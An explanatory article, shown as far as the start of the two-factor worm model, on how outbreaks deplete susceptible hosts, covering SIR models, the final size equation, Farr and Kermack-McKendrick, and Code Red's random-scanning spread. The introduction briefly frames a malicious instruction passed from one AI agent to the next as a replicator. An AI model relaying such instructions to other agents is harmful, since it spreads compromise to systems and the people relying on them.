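# How outbreaks run out of hosts: susceptible depletion in epidemics, computer worms and AI agents

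## How an outbreak uses up its hosts

Susceptible depletion is the shrinking of the pool of hosts that an infection can still reach. Each new infection removes a host from the pool and makes the next infection a little harder, so an outbreak slows down even if nobody fights it. Epidemiologists developed the idea for human diseases, and computer scientists later applied it to worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another over a network. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and often exchange messages with one another.

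A replicator is the thing that spreads, whether a virus, a worm or a malicious instruction that one AI agent passes to the next. A host is what the replicator infects, which may be a person, a computer or an agent. The susceptible pool is all the hosts that a given replicator could infect but has not yet infected. It is often much smaller than the whole population. For example, the Code Red worm of July 2001 could infect only computers running an unpatched version of one Microsoft web server.

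### What becomes of an infected host

Modellers sort hosts into compartments: S for susceptible, I for infected, and R for removed, which covers hosts that have recovered with immunity and hosts that have died. They name each model after the route that hosts take through the compartments. (The R of these names has nothing to do with the reproduction number R, which comes below.)

In an SI model, infected hosts stay infected for good. One example is herpes simplex type 1, the incurable virus that causes most cold sores. The World Health Organization estimated in *Globally, an estimated two-thirds of the population under 50 are infected* (2015) that more than 3.7 billion people under 50 carried it.

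In an SIR model, hosts leave the outbreak permanently after their infection ends. Measles fits this model well because a child who recovers from it is immune for life, with rare exceptions, according to *The impact of infection-derived immunity on disease dynamics*. In an SIS model, recovered hosts become susceptible again immediately. *Assessment of simulation-based inference methods for stochastic compartmental models in epidemiological research* uses the common cold as its example, because a cold leaves no lasting protection.

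Computers can follow either of the last two routes. Code Red lived only in a machine's memory, so a reboot removed it. But CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, pointed out that a rebooted machine was as vulnerable as before, and that many machines caught the worm while their owners were applying the patch. A rebooted machine therefore went back into the pool of susceptible hosts unless its owner also finished patching it.

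### How many and how fast

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when every other host is still susceptible. The effective reproduction number, R, is the same average later in the outbreak, after depletion and countermeasures have lowered it. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks once R is below 1.

R0 depends on how long a host stays infectious, how likely each contact is to pass the infection on, and how many contacts a host makes. The number of contacts varies with how people live, so a replicator's R0 is specific to a place and time. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, cite a review of measles that found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3. They also point out that vaccination lowers R, not R0 as is often claimed, because the definition of R0 assumes that nobody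 is immune.

Neither number shows how fast a disease spreads. Two diseases can both have an R of 2 even if an infected person takes days to infect two others with one and years with the other, as the UK Health Security Agency explains in *The R value and growth rate* (2022). Epidemiologists measure speed with the growth rate, which is how quickly new infections multiply, or the doubling time, which is how long they take to double. In the United Kingdom in March 2020, before the first lockdown, COVID-19 cases doubled every three to four days, according to the Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020). According to the same review, HIV has an R0 of around 2 in some populations and influenza about 1.3, but influenza spreads far faster because it passes from one person to the next within days, while HIV takes months or years.

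Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call the reproduction number an epidemic's strength and the growth rate its speed. They argue that modellers have paid too much attention to strength. The two terms help prevent a confusion, also common in discussions of computer worms, between how fast an outbreak spreads and how big it gets.

### A thousand hosts

This example starts with 1,000 hosts, one of them infected. In each round, every infected host contacts two others at random, infects any that are still susceptible, and then recovers with lasting immunity. This is an SIR model with an R0 of 2. The table gives average results for some of the rounds, with hosts and contacts rounded to whole numbers. A contact is wasted if it reaches a host that has already caught the infection, including one infected earlier in the same round.

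| Round | Infected hosts at the start | Contacts they make | Share of contacts wasted | New infections | New infections per infected host (R) | Hosts still susceptible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 2 | 2.00 | 997 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 1% | 8 | 1.98 | 985 |
| 5 | 15 | 31 | 4% | 30 | 1.91 | 940 |
| 7 | 54 | 108 | 16% | 91 | 1.68 | 795 |
| 9 | 133 | 265 | 42% | 155 | 1.17 | 507 |
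| 10 | 155 | 309 | 56% | 135 | 0.87 | 372 |
| 11 | 135 | 270 | 67% | 88 | 0.65 | 284 |
| 13 | 46 | 92 | 77% | 21 | 0.46 | 217 |

The replicator is the same in round 11 as in round 1, and each infected host still makes two contacts. In round 1 both contacts reach a susceptible host. By round 11 two contacts in three fail to infect a new host, so 135 infected hosts produce only 88 new infections. A running total of infections would form an S-shaped curve, related to the logistic curve that researchers fitted to Code Red.

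The early rounds show almost no sign of this. The outbreak nearly doubles in each round through round 5, and it would be hard to tell from those figures alone whether the pool had 1,000 hosts or a million.

R falls below 1 once about half the hosts have been infected. As a rough approximation, the Royal Society says transmission can no longer sustain itself once a share of 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune. That share is 50% for an R0 of 2 and 60% for an R0 of 2.5, the value researchers recorded in Wuhan early in the COVID-19 epidemic. The outbreak continues past the threshold because 155 infected hosts have yet to make their contacts at the end of round 9. The chains of transmission they start infect about 300 more hosts.

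### Saturation and burnout

When the last infected host recovers, about 800 of the 1,000 have had the infection. That share, 80%, is the final size of the outbreak, and the final size equation gives it from R0 without working through the rounds. The other 200 or so hosts are still as susceptible as they were at the start. They escape because the infected hosts recover before contacting them. An outbreak has burned out when it ends this way, with infected hosts recovering, dying or being cleaned faster than new infections replace them.

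If infected hosts never recover and keep contacting two others in every round, the model becomes an SI model. On average, 481 hosts are infected after six rounds and 960 after eight, and only about one host remains uninfected after ten. Growth levels off because the replicator has reached nearly every host it could reach, which is called saturation. Those hosts may stay infected indefinitely, so a worm that has stopped spreading this way may still be as harmful as before.

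If hosts instead recover after one round and become susceptible again, as in an SIS model, the outbreak settles at about 320 infected hosts in each round, because recoveries keep refilling the pool of susceptible hosts.

*The probability of epidemic burnout in the stochastic SIR model* (Parsons, Bolker and colleagues, 2024) uses "burnout" more narrowly, to mean the extinction of a new pathogen after a major epidemic. Its model includes births, which slowly add susceptible hosts. Burnout is still almost certain in the model for typical short infections that leave immunity, given a human population of realistic size that mixes evenly. Such diseases do persist in the real world, so something besides births must be keeping them going.

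Chance matters most when few hosts are infected. *Does homologous reinfection drive multiple-wave influenza outbreaks?* reports simulations of a 1971 influenza outbreak on Tristan da Cunha, a remote South Atlantic island with a very small population. In the simulations, the risk that the virus would die out stayed below 5% through the first wave and the lull that followed. It rose quickly only as the second wave waned, by which time most islanders who had been susceptible to reinfection had gained long-term protection.

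### Other reasons why outbreaks end

A falling curve is weak evidence of depletion, because several other causes bend it in the same direction. Some outbreaks never get going at all. In *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics*, 301 of 1,000 simulated outbreaks died out early by bad luck, although R0 was above 1. (The table above hides this possibility, since every infected host in it makes exactly two contacts.)

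Countermeasures are the most familiar alternative to depletion. In January 2013 influenza spread through a Chinese middle school of about 2,500 pupils. On 17 January the authorities isolated the sick and closed the school for five days, and cases began to fall the next day. *Evaluating the effects of common control measures for influenza A (H1N1) outbreak* reports that new cases rose again when the pupils came back on 22 January to sit exams. Such a rebound is about the clearest sign possible that plenty of susceptible hosts remained. Vaccination and software patches are countermeasures that do work by emptying the pool of susceptible hosts, but unlike in depletion, the hosts leave it without having been infected.

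Isolation can also block the route of infection while the hosts remain susceptible. *The Causation of Epidemics* (1909), an article in *The Hospital*, observed that typhoid epidemics by then usually ended because most people no longer came into contact with the bacillus. Probably only a small share of them could have resisted it.

People also change their behaviour without being ordered to. *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* can account for the geographical pattern of the 2014–16 Ebola epidemic in Guinea by assuming that people grow more careful where the disease is present. The modellers chose the strength of that effect rather than deriving it from data, so the fit is little evidence on its own. Attendance at risky funerals did decline over the period, which also suggests that people became more careful.

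A designed replicator can include an instruction to stop spreading, which no natural virus has. Code Red's author programmed it to stop at midnight, Universal Time, at the end of 19 July 2001. By then it had infected 359,104 computers in about 13 hours. Growth was already slowing because fewer vulnerable computers remained uninfected and owners had been patching, rebooting and filtering machines all day. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) concluded that the worm would have infected more machines without the cutoff.

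An outbreak can seem short of hosts when it is only searching for them poorly. An earlier version of the same worm wasted most of its contacts while nearly all the vulnerable machines were still uninfected. A flaw in its random number generator made every infected machine work through the same list of addresses in the same order, so each newly infected machine began by probing computers that were already infected or could not be. That version spread slowly, according to CAIDA. A week later, a corrected version spread quickly through the vulnerable machines.

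In *How epidemics end*, the historians Charters and Heitman (2021) warn against attributing the end of an epidemic to a single cause, as in the story that removing the handle of the Broad Street pump stopped a cholera outbreak in London. People tend to settle on such explanations afterwards. Few epidemic diseases disappear. More often, a society declares an epidemic over once cases fall to a level it is prepared to live with.

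### The question of pool size and speed

In the thousand-host example, about 800 hosts catch the infection whether a round lasts a minute or a year. Similarly, according to the Royal Society, R0 largely determines how many cases there will be in an epidemic that nobody tries to control, and the time from one infection to the next largely determines how long the epidemic lasts.

But the example leaves out how people respond to an outbreak. They patch machines, develop vaccines and stay at home, all of which takes time, and a fast replicator may spread before they can act. The example also fixes the pool at 1,000, although an attacker able to find new ways to infect hosts could enlarge it during the outbreak. And it counts infections, though the harm an infection does can vary greatly between hosts. Does the total damage from a replicator depend on the size of its susceptible pool or on how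 fast it spreads?

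## 1840 to 1927: from Farr's curves to the final size equation

Daniel Bernoulli applied mathematics to an infectious disease in 1760, when he studied inoculation against smallpox. Two competing explanations of why epidemics end came later. *The field theoretical ABC of epidemic dynamics* (Cacciapaglia, Cot and colleagues, 2021) names them after two Victorian physicians, John Snow and William Farr. Snow's hypothesis, from his work of 1853, is susceptible depletion: an epidemic ends because too few people remain for it to infect. Farr's hypothesis, from his work of 1866, is that the infecting organism loses potency with each new person it infects. Farr was also the first to find a pattern in the numbers from epidemics.

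### Farr's curves

Farr worked for almost 40 years at the General Register Office, which recorded births, deaths and marriages in England and Wales. In an appendix to its annual report of 1840, he examined a smallpox epidemic that had killed more than 30,000 people in two and a half years. An April 1841 review of the *Second Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths, and Marriages* reprints his figures for London, where deaths rose from 257 in the first quarter to 1,145 in the fourth, then fell to 60 in the tenth.

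Farr smoothed the decline by averaging each quarter with the next. He found he could roughly reproduce these averages by dividing each one by a growing number to get the next. The divisor started at 1.14 and grew by a factor of 1.39 at each later step.

| Quarters averaged | Registered deaths | Farr's calculated deaths | Divisor applied to the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th and 5th | 1,103 | 1,103 | |
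| 5th and 6th | 959 | 967 | 1.14 |
| 6th and 7th | 611 | 611 | 1.58 |
| 7th and 8th | 240 | 278 | 2.20 |
| 8th and 9th | 91 | 91 | 3.06 |

Three of the five figures match exactly, but this is weak evidence for the rule. Farr knew how the epidemic had ended and had three numbers to choose (the starting figure, the first divisor and the factor of 1.39), and a curve of this kind can always pass through three points. Only the other two figures test the rule, and one is 16% too high.

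The cattle plague of 1865–66 was a harder test, because Farr made his forecast while cases were still rising. The Medical Officer of Health for Hackney, in London, dated the earliest known case to 24 June 1865. A member of Parliament claimed that the disease would keep growing exponentially. According to *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, Farr compared the number of cases in successive four-week periods and noticed that the ratio of each count to the previous one was falling, although the counts were still rising. He predicted a large epidemic that would end within months.

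Santillana, Tuite and colleagues (2016) recount in *Relatedness of the Incidence Decay with Exponential Adjustment (IDEA) Model* that Farr was right. During the epidemic, the Hackney officer wrote in a report, now in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse* collection, that deaths had "almost precisely corresponded" with Farr's curve. Later forecasters who used the same method were sometimes badly wrong.

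Farr's ratio is close to what epidemiologists now call R, and the two are equal if each period lasts one generation of infection. In the thousand-host example, too, the ratio began to fall well before the number of new infections did.

### A curve with more than one possible cause

Farr never published the mathematics behind his forecast. John Brownlee, a Scottish physician and statistician, later wrote it as a formula:

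cases at time t = exp(−At² + Bt + C)

Here exp is the exponential function, and A, B and C are constants that the modeller fits to the epidemic. C sets the scale, B sets the early growth, and A makes the curve peak and then fall. The curve has the bell shape of the normal distribution.

The formula has no term for susceptible hosts. Santillana and colleagues show that an epidemic follows it whenever R falls by the same percentage in each generation, whatever the reason. If R starts at 2 and falls by 10% each generation, an epidemic that begins with one case peaks in the seventh generation, after about 60 cases in all. In a city of a million people, almost everyone would still be susceptible. Better hygiene, frightened people staying at home or a weakening germ could all produce this curve.

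According to Brownlee, Farr gave three explanations for why epidemics decline, without choosing between them: people who recovered were no longer susceptible, deaths thinned out the population, and the disease lost strength at every transmission. The label "Farr's hypothesis" covers only the last.

Brownlee had degrees in mathematics and medicine from Glasgow and had run fever hospitals there before he became head of statistics at Britain's new Medical Research Committee in 1914. He found that case counts in many epidemics rose and fell almost symmetrically, and concluded that only a decline in the organism's infectivity could reasonably explain this (Farewell and Johnson, 2013, *Dr John Brownlee*). He was attached to the idea, and in 1908 he proposed that the growth of nations depends on a "germinal vitality" that wanes in a similar way.

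Ronald Ross, known for his work on malaria, started instead from the assumption that new infections depend on how many susceptible people there are, and worked out the curve from that. His equations also gave an almost symmetrical curve when an epidemic was short and sharp, so symmetry could not show whether depletion had ended an epidemic. Brownlee admitted in 1915 that Ross's work meant he had to reconsider his arguments, and that he might have misread one of Ross's equations, but he still thought other causes might matter more than depletion. Ross would not dismiss Brownlee's results until somebody had tried to fit Ross's own curves to real cases.

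### Measles comes back

Measles offered better evidence for depletion than any single epidemic, because it kept returning. The Hospital's *The County Council and Public Health* (1907) reported that measles in London sprang "into fatal prominence in alternate years". If each epidemic ended because the germ weakened as it spread, something had to restore its strength every two years. Depletion explains the return more simply, since children are born all the time and most of them have never had measles.

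The physician William Hamer delivered *The Milroy lectures on epidemic diseases in England* (1906) to the Royal College of Physicians. He argued that the supply of susceptible people governs the course of measles, because an epidemic runs it down and the next one cannot begin until births have built it up again.

A cruder version of the idea was already circulating. The Hospital's *Epidemiological Society*, an account of an earlier paper by Hamer in January 1897, describes a theory that an epidemic clears away everyone of a susceptible age and cannot return until others reach that age. A Dr Ransome had shown that this theory did not explain the facts.

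According to Cacciapaglia and colleagues, Hamer added an early form of the law of mass action, which he used without stating it outright. Under this law, the number of new cases is proportional to the number of current cases multiplied by the number of susceptible people. An epidemic can therefore end while many people are still susceptible, because it shrinks once there are too few of them for each case to lead to at least one more on average.

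Vaccination later reduced the number of children susceptible to measles. In countries with high coverage, the two-year cycle gave way to irregular outbreaks, according to PLoS Medicine's *Modeling Measles Epidemics* (2005). This is what one would expect if the arrival of susceptible children had determined the timing of outbreaks.

### The SIR equations

In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927), Kermack and McKendrick, working in Edinburgh, turned mass action into a general theory. They asked whether an epidemic ends only when no susceptible people are left, or can end while many remain. The usual explanations were that the susceptible people had all gone or that the germ had lost virulence, and they found that neither was necessary. In their theory, an epidemic declines because the susceptible population has been depleted below a threshold, which need not be zero.

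They assumed that everyone is equally susceptible at the start, that one infection gives complete immunity, and that the population changes only through deaths from the disease. The best-known special case in their paper is the SIR model. In modern notation, with each compartment as a share of the population, it has three equations:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

- s, i and r are the shares of hosts that are susceptible, infected and removed. They always add up to 1.
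- t is time, and ds/dt is the rate at which s changes. The other two rates work the same way.
- β (beta) is the number of contacts per unit of time in which an infected host would pass the infection to a susceptible one.
- γ (gamma) is the rate at which infected hosts recover or die. An infection lasts 1/γ on average.

An infected host makes β contacts per unit of time, but only a share s of them are with susceptible hosts. New infections therefore appear at the rate βsi, the product in the law of mass action. Each new infection moves a host from the susceptible compartment to the infected compartment, while recoveries and deaths remove hosts from the infected compartment at the rate γi.

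An infected host makes β contacts per unit of time for a period of 1/γ, so R0 = β/γ. Later in the outbreak, only a share s of those contacts reach susceptible hosts, so R = R0 × s. The number of infected hosts peaks when R falls to 1, which happens when s = 1/R0.

### Dividing out time

The equations say how fast s and i change. To find out how large the outbreak gets, it is enough to know how they change relative to each other. Dividing the equation for i by the equation for s gives:

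di/ds = (βsi − γi) / (−βsi) = −1 + 1/(R0 × s)

The equation no longer contains time, and β and γ appear only as their ratio, R0. Outbreaks with the same R0 therefore have the same relationship between the share infected and the share still susceptible, however fast they spread.

Adding up these changes from the start of the outbreak, when s is almost 1 and i is almost 0, gives the whole path (ln is the natural logarithm):

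i = 1 − s + ln(s)/R0

The outbreak is over when i is back to 0. If z is the final size, the share of hosts still susceptible at that point is 1 − z. Putting these values into the equation for the path gives ln(1 − z) = −R0 × z, or:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

This is the final size equation. Because z is on both sides, it is usually solved by guessing a value and using each result as the next guess. For an R0 of 2, a first guess of 0.5 on the right-hand side gives 0.63. Putting 0.63 back in gives 0.72, the next two rounds give 0.76 and 0.78, and the results settle at 0.797.

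Counting contacts shows why the equation holds. Over the whole outbreak, a share z of the hosts become infected, and each makes R0 potentially infectious contacts. The average host therefore receives R0 × z of them. If the contacts land at random, the chance of receiving none, and so escaping infection, is exp(−R0 × z). With an R0 of 2, the average host receives about 1.6 contacts, and about 20% of hosts receive none.

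In *Modeling Network Worm Outbreaks*, Foley (2015) uses the same division to prove that a worm spreading through a company network leaves some computers uninfected if infected machines are removed at a steady rate and nobody protects the others.

Kermack and McKendrick's general equation also covers diseases in which infectiousness rises and falls during the illness. The final size depends only on the total infectiousness of a case over its whole course. A disease that people pass on mostly on the first day will infect the same share of the population as one that they pass on mostly on the tenth, if both have the same R0.

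### Overshoot

The table gives the results for four values of R0, rounded to whole percentages.

| R0 | Still susceptible at the peak | Infected at once at the peak | Infected by the end (final size) | Never infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 6% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 94% | 6% |
| 5 | 20% | 48% | 99% | 1% |

With an R0 of 2, the peak comes when half the hosts are still susceptible. The equation for the path then gives i = 1 − 0.5 + ln(0.5)/2, or about 0.15. So about 15% of hosts are infected at the peak, and the remaining 35% have already had the infection.

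As in the thousand-host example, the outbreak continues past this point because those 15% are still infectious. R falls only as more hosts are infected, from 1 at the peak to about 0.4 at the end. Another 30% of hosts are infected before transmission stops, bringing the total to 80%. Epidemiologists call the infections beyond the threshold the overshoot.

The overshoot happens because many hosts are still infected when the epidemic reaches the threshold. If vaccination made half the hosts immune before the infection arrived, R would start at 1 and no large outbreak could follow. When hosts become immune only by being infected, the infection spreads to well over half of them.

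Kermack and McKendrick found that when the population density is slightly above the threshold, an epidemic infects about twice the excess. If the threshold is 1,000 people per square mile and the density is 1,050, about 100 people per square mile catch the disease. That leaves about 950 susceptible, as far below the threshold as the population started above it. The rule becomes inaccurate for larger values of R0. With an R0 of 2, the excess is half the population, so doubling it would wrongly imply that everybody catches the disease.

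In Kermack and McKendrick's model, hosts in a denser population have more contacts, so R0 rises with the number of hosts in a given area. They warned that if a population keeps growing while the threshold density stays the same, the longer an epidemic is delayed, the worse it will be.

An outbreak can also infect nearly everyone before it ends. A large share of hosts escapes infection only when R0 is low. With an R0 of 5, more than 99% of hosts are infected by the time the outbreak ends.

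### A minute or a week

Suppose two replicators both have an R0 of 2. Hosts infected by the first make two infectious contacts a minute and stay infected for a minute on average, while hosts infected by the second make two a week and stay infected for a week on average. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the first replicator's outbreak runs 10,080 times as fast.

| | One-minute replicator | One-week replicator |
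|---|---|---|
| β | 2 per minute | 2 per week |
| γ | 1 per minute | 1 per week |
| R0 | 2 | 2 |
| Early doubling time | 42 seconds | 4.9 days |
| Infected at once at the peak | 15% | 15% |
| Final size | 80% | 80% |

Both outbreaks infect the same share of hosts and follow the same course, but one runs 10,080 times as fast. Cacciapaglia and colleagues call this property time-scale invariance. Multiplying all the rates by some number and dividing all the times by it changes nothing else. In a pool of a thousand hosts, an outbreak takes a little under twenty rounds, so the fast one would finish in less than twenty minutes and the slow one in about four months.

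Conversely, outbreaks that grow equally fast at first can reach different final sizes, so someone watching an outbreak begin can't predict its final size from the doubling time alone. Early on, the number of infected hosts grows at the rate β − γ. Three replicators with a β of 3, 2 and 1.5 per day and a γ of 2, 1 and 0.5 per day would all grow at a rate of 1 per day and double about every 17 hours. Their R0 values would be 1.5, 2 and 3, and they would eventually infect 58%, 80% and 94% of the hosts.

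Speed and R0 often rise together, which helps explain why people confuse them. If a replicator makes more contacts per minute and its infections last just as long, both its growth rate and its R0 rise. The final size also increases, but by less the higher R0 already is. Raising R0 from 1.5 to 3 adds 36 percentage points to the final size, while raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than one because almost nobody is left to infect.

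If R0 stays the same, the number of infections grows in proportion to the size of the pool. With an R0 of 2, an outbreak infects about 800 hosts in a pool of 1,000 and about 8,000 in a pool of 10,000. However high R0 is, the smaller pool can't have more than 1,000 infections. In this model, the number of hosts infected depends on the size of the pool and on R0, and the speed of spread matters only where it changes R0.

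### What the proof assumes

The result assumes, among other things, random mixing, in which every host is equally likely to meet every other. Real hosts meet neighbours and colleagues more often than strangers, and some make far more contacts than others, which usually makes the final size smaller than the equation predicts. The result also assumes a closed population, in which no births, new arrivals or loss of immunity add susceptible hosts. The measles epidemics Hamer studied violate this assumption, although a single epidemic can be short enough for births to make little difference.

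For the question of speed, the most important assumption is that nobody responds. Suppose instead that people protect half of the remaining susceptible hosts every day, starting when the first host is infected. The one-minute replicator finishes spreading before they have protected about 1% of the hosts, and it still infects close to 80% of the pool. Against the one-week replicator, they push R down to 1 within a day, so the first infected host infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. Since the two replicators have the same R0 and the same pool, the difference in outcome comes almost entirely from their speed.

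A response can also lower the peak without minimizing total infections. Foley simulated a worm in a network of 1,000 computers, 100 of them already infected, and divided a fixed amount of effort between removing infected machines and protecting susceptible ones. The peak was lowest when more of the effort went to removal, but total infections were lowest when more went to protection, because that directly reduced the number of susceptible computers.

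### The plague in Bombay

Kermack and McKendrick compared their model with weekly death counts from one epidemic, an outbreak of plague on the island of Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. Since at least 80 to 90% of reported cases were fatal, they treated the death rate as roughly equal to the removal rate, dr/dt in the SIR model.

Kermack and McKendrick could not solve the equations exactly, so they used an approximation for small epidemics, which produces a symmetrical hump. According to *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, they chose its constants by eye to fit the recorded deaths. The curve peaks at 890 deaths a week, in about the seventeenth week, and fits fairly well.

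Kermack and McKendrick noted that plague in people reflected plague in rats, with fleas carrying it between them. To apply their model, they had to assume, among other things, that every susceptible rat on the island of Bombay was equally likely to catch plague and that there were enough fleas for it to behave like a contagious disease. They wrote that none of the assumptions strictly held and that readers should not draw conclusions from the values of the constants.

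Later authors reproduced the chart without always keeping the warnings in mind. In *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*, Bacaër (2012) writes that it became the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology. He found that the fit requires quite unrealistic values for the constants. A more serious problem is that reports from the time show plague returning to Bombay every year from 1897 until at least 1911, in a marked seasonal pattern. He concluded that the 1906 epidemic followed the seasons and was "clearly not a good example" of one that stopped because the number of susceptible people had fallen below a threshold.

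The size of the epidemic is also evidence against depletion among people, since the fitted curve adds up to about 8,900 deaths in a city of several hundred thousand. Depletion among the rats is harder to rule out and may have played some part. But the chart cannot show that it did, because a seasonal epidemic can rise and fall in the same way. Brownlee's symmetrical curves could not show that germs grow weaker for the same reason.

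## 2001: Code Red and the logistic model of a worm

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM began applying epidemic models to computer viruses in 1991. Viruses then usually spread on disks that people swapped, so an infected computer could reach only a few others. As Zou, Gong and Towsley explain in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (2002), Kephart and White replaced random mixing with networks, such as a grid or a tree-like hierarchy, in which each computer could infect only its neighbours. They used an SIS model, in which a cleaned computer could catch the virus again immediately.

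*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) compared such models with virus incidents in a large group of PCs. Few of the known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially. Local swapping can explain this, because a virus that spreads that way soon runs short of susceptible machines nearby, even if most machines elsewhere are still susceptible.

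Code Red chose its targets at random from the whole range of about 4.3 billion internet addresses, so any infected machine could reach any vulnerable one that was openly connected to the internet. The worm therefore couldn't use up the hosts in one neighbourhood while others remained out of reach. The assumption of random mixing was close to the truth for this worm, though it was doubtful for the rats of Bombay.

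### 19 July 2001

The security company eEye disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The faulty first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July. The corrected version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July.

Each infected machine ran 99 searches in parallel. Each search picked a random address, tried to connect for up to 21 seconds, and sent a copy of the worm if a web server answered. The worm infected about 359,000 machines before midnight. At its fastest, it infected more than 2,000 a minute.

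*Code-Red*, a 2002 CAIDA paper by Moore, Shannon and claffy, traced 44% of the infected machines to the United States and 11% to Korea. When the worm returned in August, the number of active machines rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Production web servers normally run all night, so many of the infected machines were probably office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server and so had little reason to patch it.

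### Staniford's equation

Less than eight hours after the worm stopped spreading, Stuart Staniford, president of the security company Silicon Defense, posted a model of the outbreak to a mailing list. Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, described it as "late night, hasty math". He later named it the random constant spread model. It uses four quantities:

- N is the number of vulnerable machines, which he treated as fixed.
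- a is the share of them that the worm has infected.
- K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start of the outbreak.
- t is the time in hours.

Staniford assumed that K is the same for every infected machine, that the worm picks its targets at random, and that infected machines stay infected. At any moment there are N × a infected machines. Each finds K vulnerable machines per hour, but a share a of these already have the worm, which leaves K(1 − a) new infections per hour. In a short time dt, the number of infected machines therefore grows by:

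N da = (N a) × K(1 − a) dt

Dividing both sides by N and dt gives:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

This is the SI model, with K in the place of β. To solve it, put everything that contains a on one side:

da / (a(1 − a)) = K dt

The left side is the same as da/a + da/(1 − a). Adding up the changes on both sides gives:

ln(a/(1 − a)) = K(t − T)

a = exp(K(t − T)) / (1 + exp(K(t − T)))

The last line is the logistic formula, where T is the time at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. Growth is almost exponential well before T, and well after T almost every vulnerable machine has the worm. With a K of 1.8, the infected share rises from 1% to 99% in about five hours.

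Ken Eichmann of the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio had counted the probes reaching his site each hour, and Staniford fitted the model to these counts. If every infected machine scans at the same rate, the number of probes is proportional to the number of infected machines. The 2002 paper *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, gives the fitted constants as a K of 1.8, a T of 11.9 hours and a maximum of 510,000 probes an hour. The last two columns of the table follow from these constants.

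| Hour of the day | Probes recorded | Probes in the model | Share infected in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16,819 | 3,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 36,589 | 16,000 | 3% |
| 11 | 116,083 | 84,000 | 17% |
| 12 | 295,348 | 278,000 | 54% |
| 13 | 466,542 | 448,000 | 88% |
| 14 | 520,973 | 499,000 | 98% |
| 15 | 513,513 | 508,000 | over 99% |
| 16 | 513,894 | 510,000 | over 99% |

The site had been receiving about 13,000 probes an hour before the outbreak. With those added to the model's predictions, the totals are within 2% of the recorded counts from hour 12 onwards, but up to a fifth too low earlier.

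A good fit with three adjustable numbers proves little, as Farr's smallpox figures showed. But Staniford also concluded that someone had released a new version of Code Red that morning, because the only version analysts had taken apart was the faulty one, which should have spread slowly and linearly. Analysts who took the new worm apart confirmed his conclusion.

### A smaller pool makes a slower worm

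N does not appear in the final equation, which seems to suggest that the size of the pool has no effect on speed. But K itself depends on N. A random probe is more likely to find a vulnerable machine if there are more of them, as Zou, Towsley and Gong (2006), in *On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies*, make explicit:

K = probes per hour from each infected machine × N / number of addresses scanned

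With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, about one probe in 12,000 finds one. Each machine infected with Code Red sent an estimated 358 probes a minute, or 21,480 an hour, which gives a K of 1.8 vulnerable machines found per hour.

Working backwards from a K of 1.8 gives a rate of exactly 358, so this match does not independently support Staniford's estimate. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes a second, which would make K about 3.3. Computers often repeat a connection request that gets no answer, so some of those probes may have been repeats.

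The speed of a random-scanning worm depends on both its scanning rate and the size of the vulnerable pool. At any given scanning rate, halving the pool halves K and doubles the time infections take to double. A smaller pool therefore means both fewer infections and slower growth, so defenders who patch machines before an outbreak also gain time to patch more of them during it.

### Twenty-three minutes or thirty-seven

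In the early, exponential phase, the doubling time is ln(2)/K, or about 23 minutes for a K of 1.8 per hour. But *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of about 37 minutes for Code Red.

They did not explain the figure. It is most likely 1/K, the time in which exponential growth multiplies infections by 2.72 instead of by 2. In another version of the CAIDA paper on Code Red, Moore, Shannon and Brown fitted the July outbreak with a K of 1.6 per hour, which gives a 1/K of 37.5 minutes and a doubling time of 26 minutes. The published figures for the Slammer worm fit the same explanation. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) plots its spread with a K of 6.7 per minute, so 1/K is about 9 seconds, close to the published doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

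Eichmann's counts also support the shorter doubling time. After subtracting the usual background, the number of probes at his site increased more than sixfold between hours 9 and 10, and more than fourfold in the next hour. If the worm had doubled every 37 minutes, the number would only have tripled each hour.

### Had the worm run out of machines?

Staniford concluded that the worm had infected almost every vulnerable server within hours. The count of probes had levelled off well before the worm's programmed stop at midnight UTC, so the stop could not have caused this. But the count would also level off if owners disconnected infected machines as fast as the worm infected new ones, or if congested networks slowed the scanning.

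Later data suggested that something like this had happened. Probe counts from Eichmann's network and one other fell between 20:00 and midnight UTC. In Staniford's model the number of probes can never fall, because infected machines stay infected and keep scanning at the same rate.

Zou and colleagues proposed the two-factor model to explain the fall. The first factor is people, who clean infected machines and protect susceptible ones. The second is congestion, which slows the worm's scanning. The model sorts machines into four groups that add up to N:

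- S is the number of susceptible machines.
- I is the number of infected machines that are still scanning.
- R is the number of infected machines that people have cleaned or cut off.
- Q is the number of machines that people protected before the worm reached them.

J, the total that the worm has ever infected, is I + R. The equations are:

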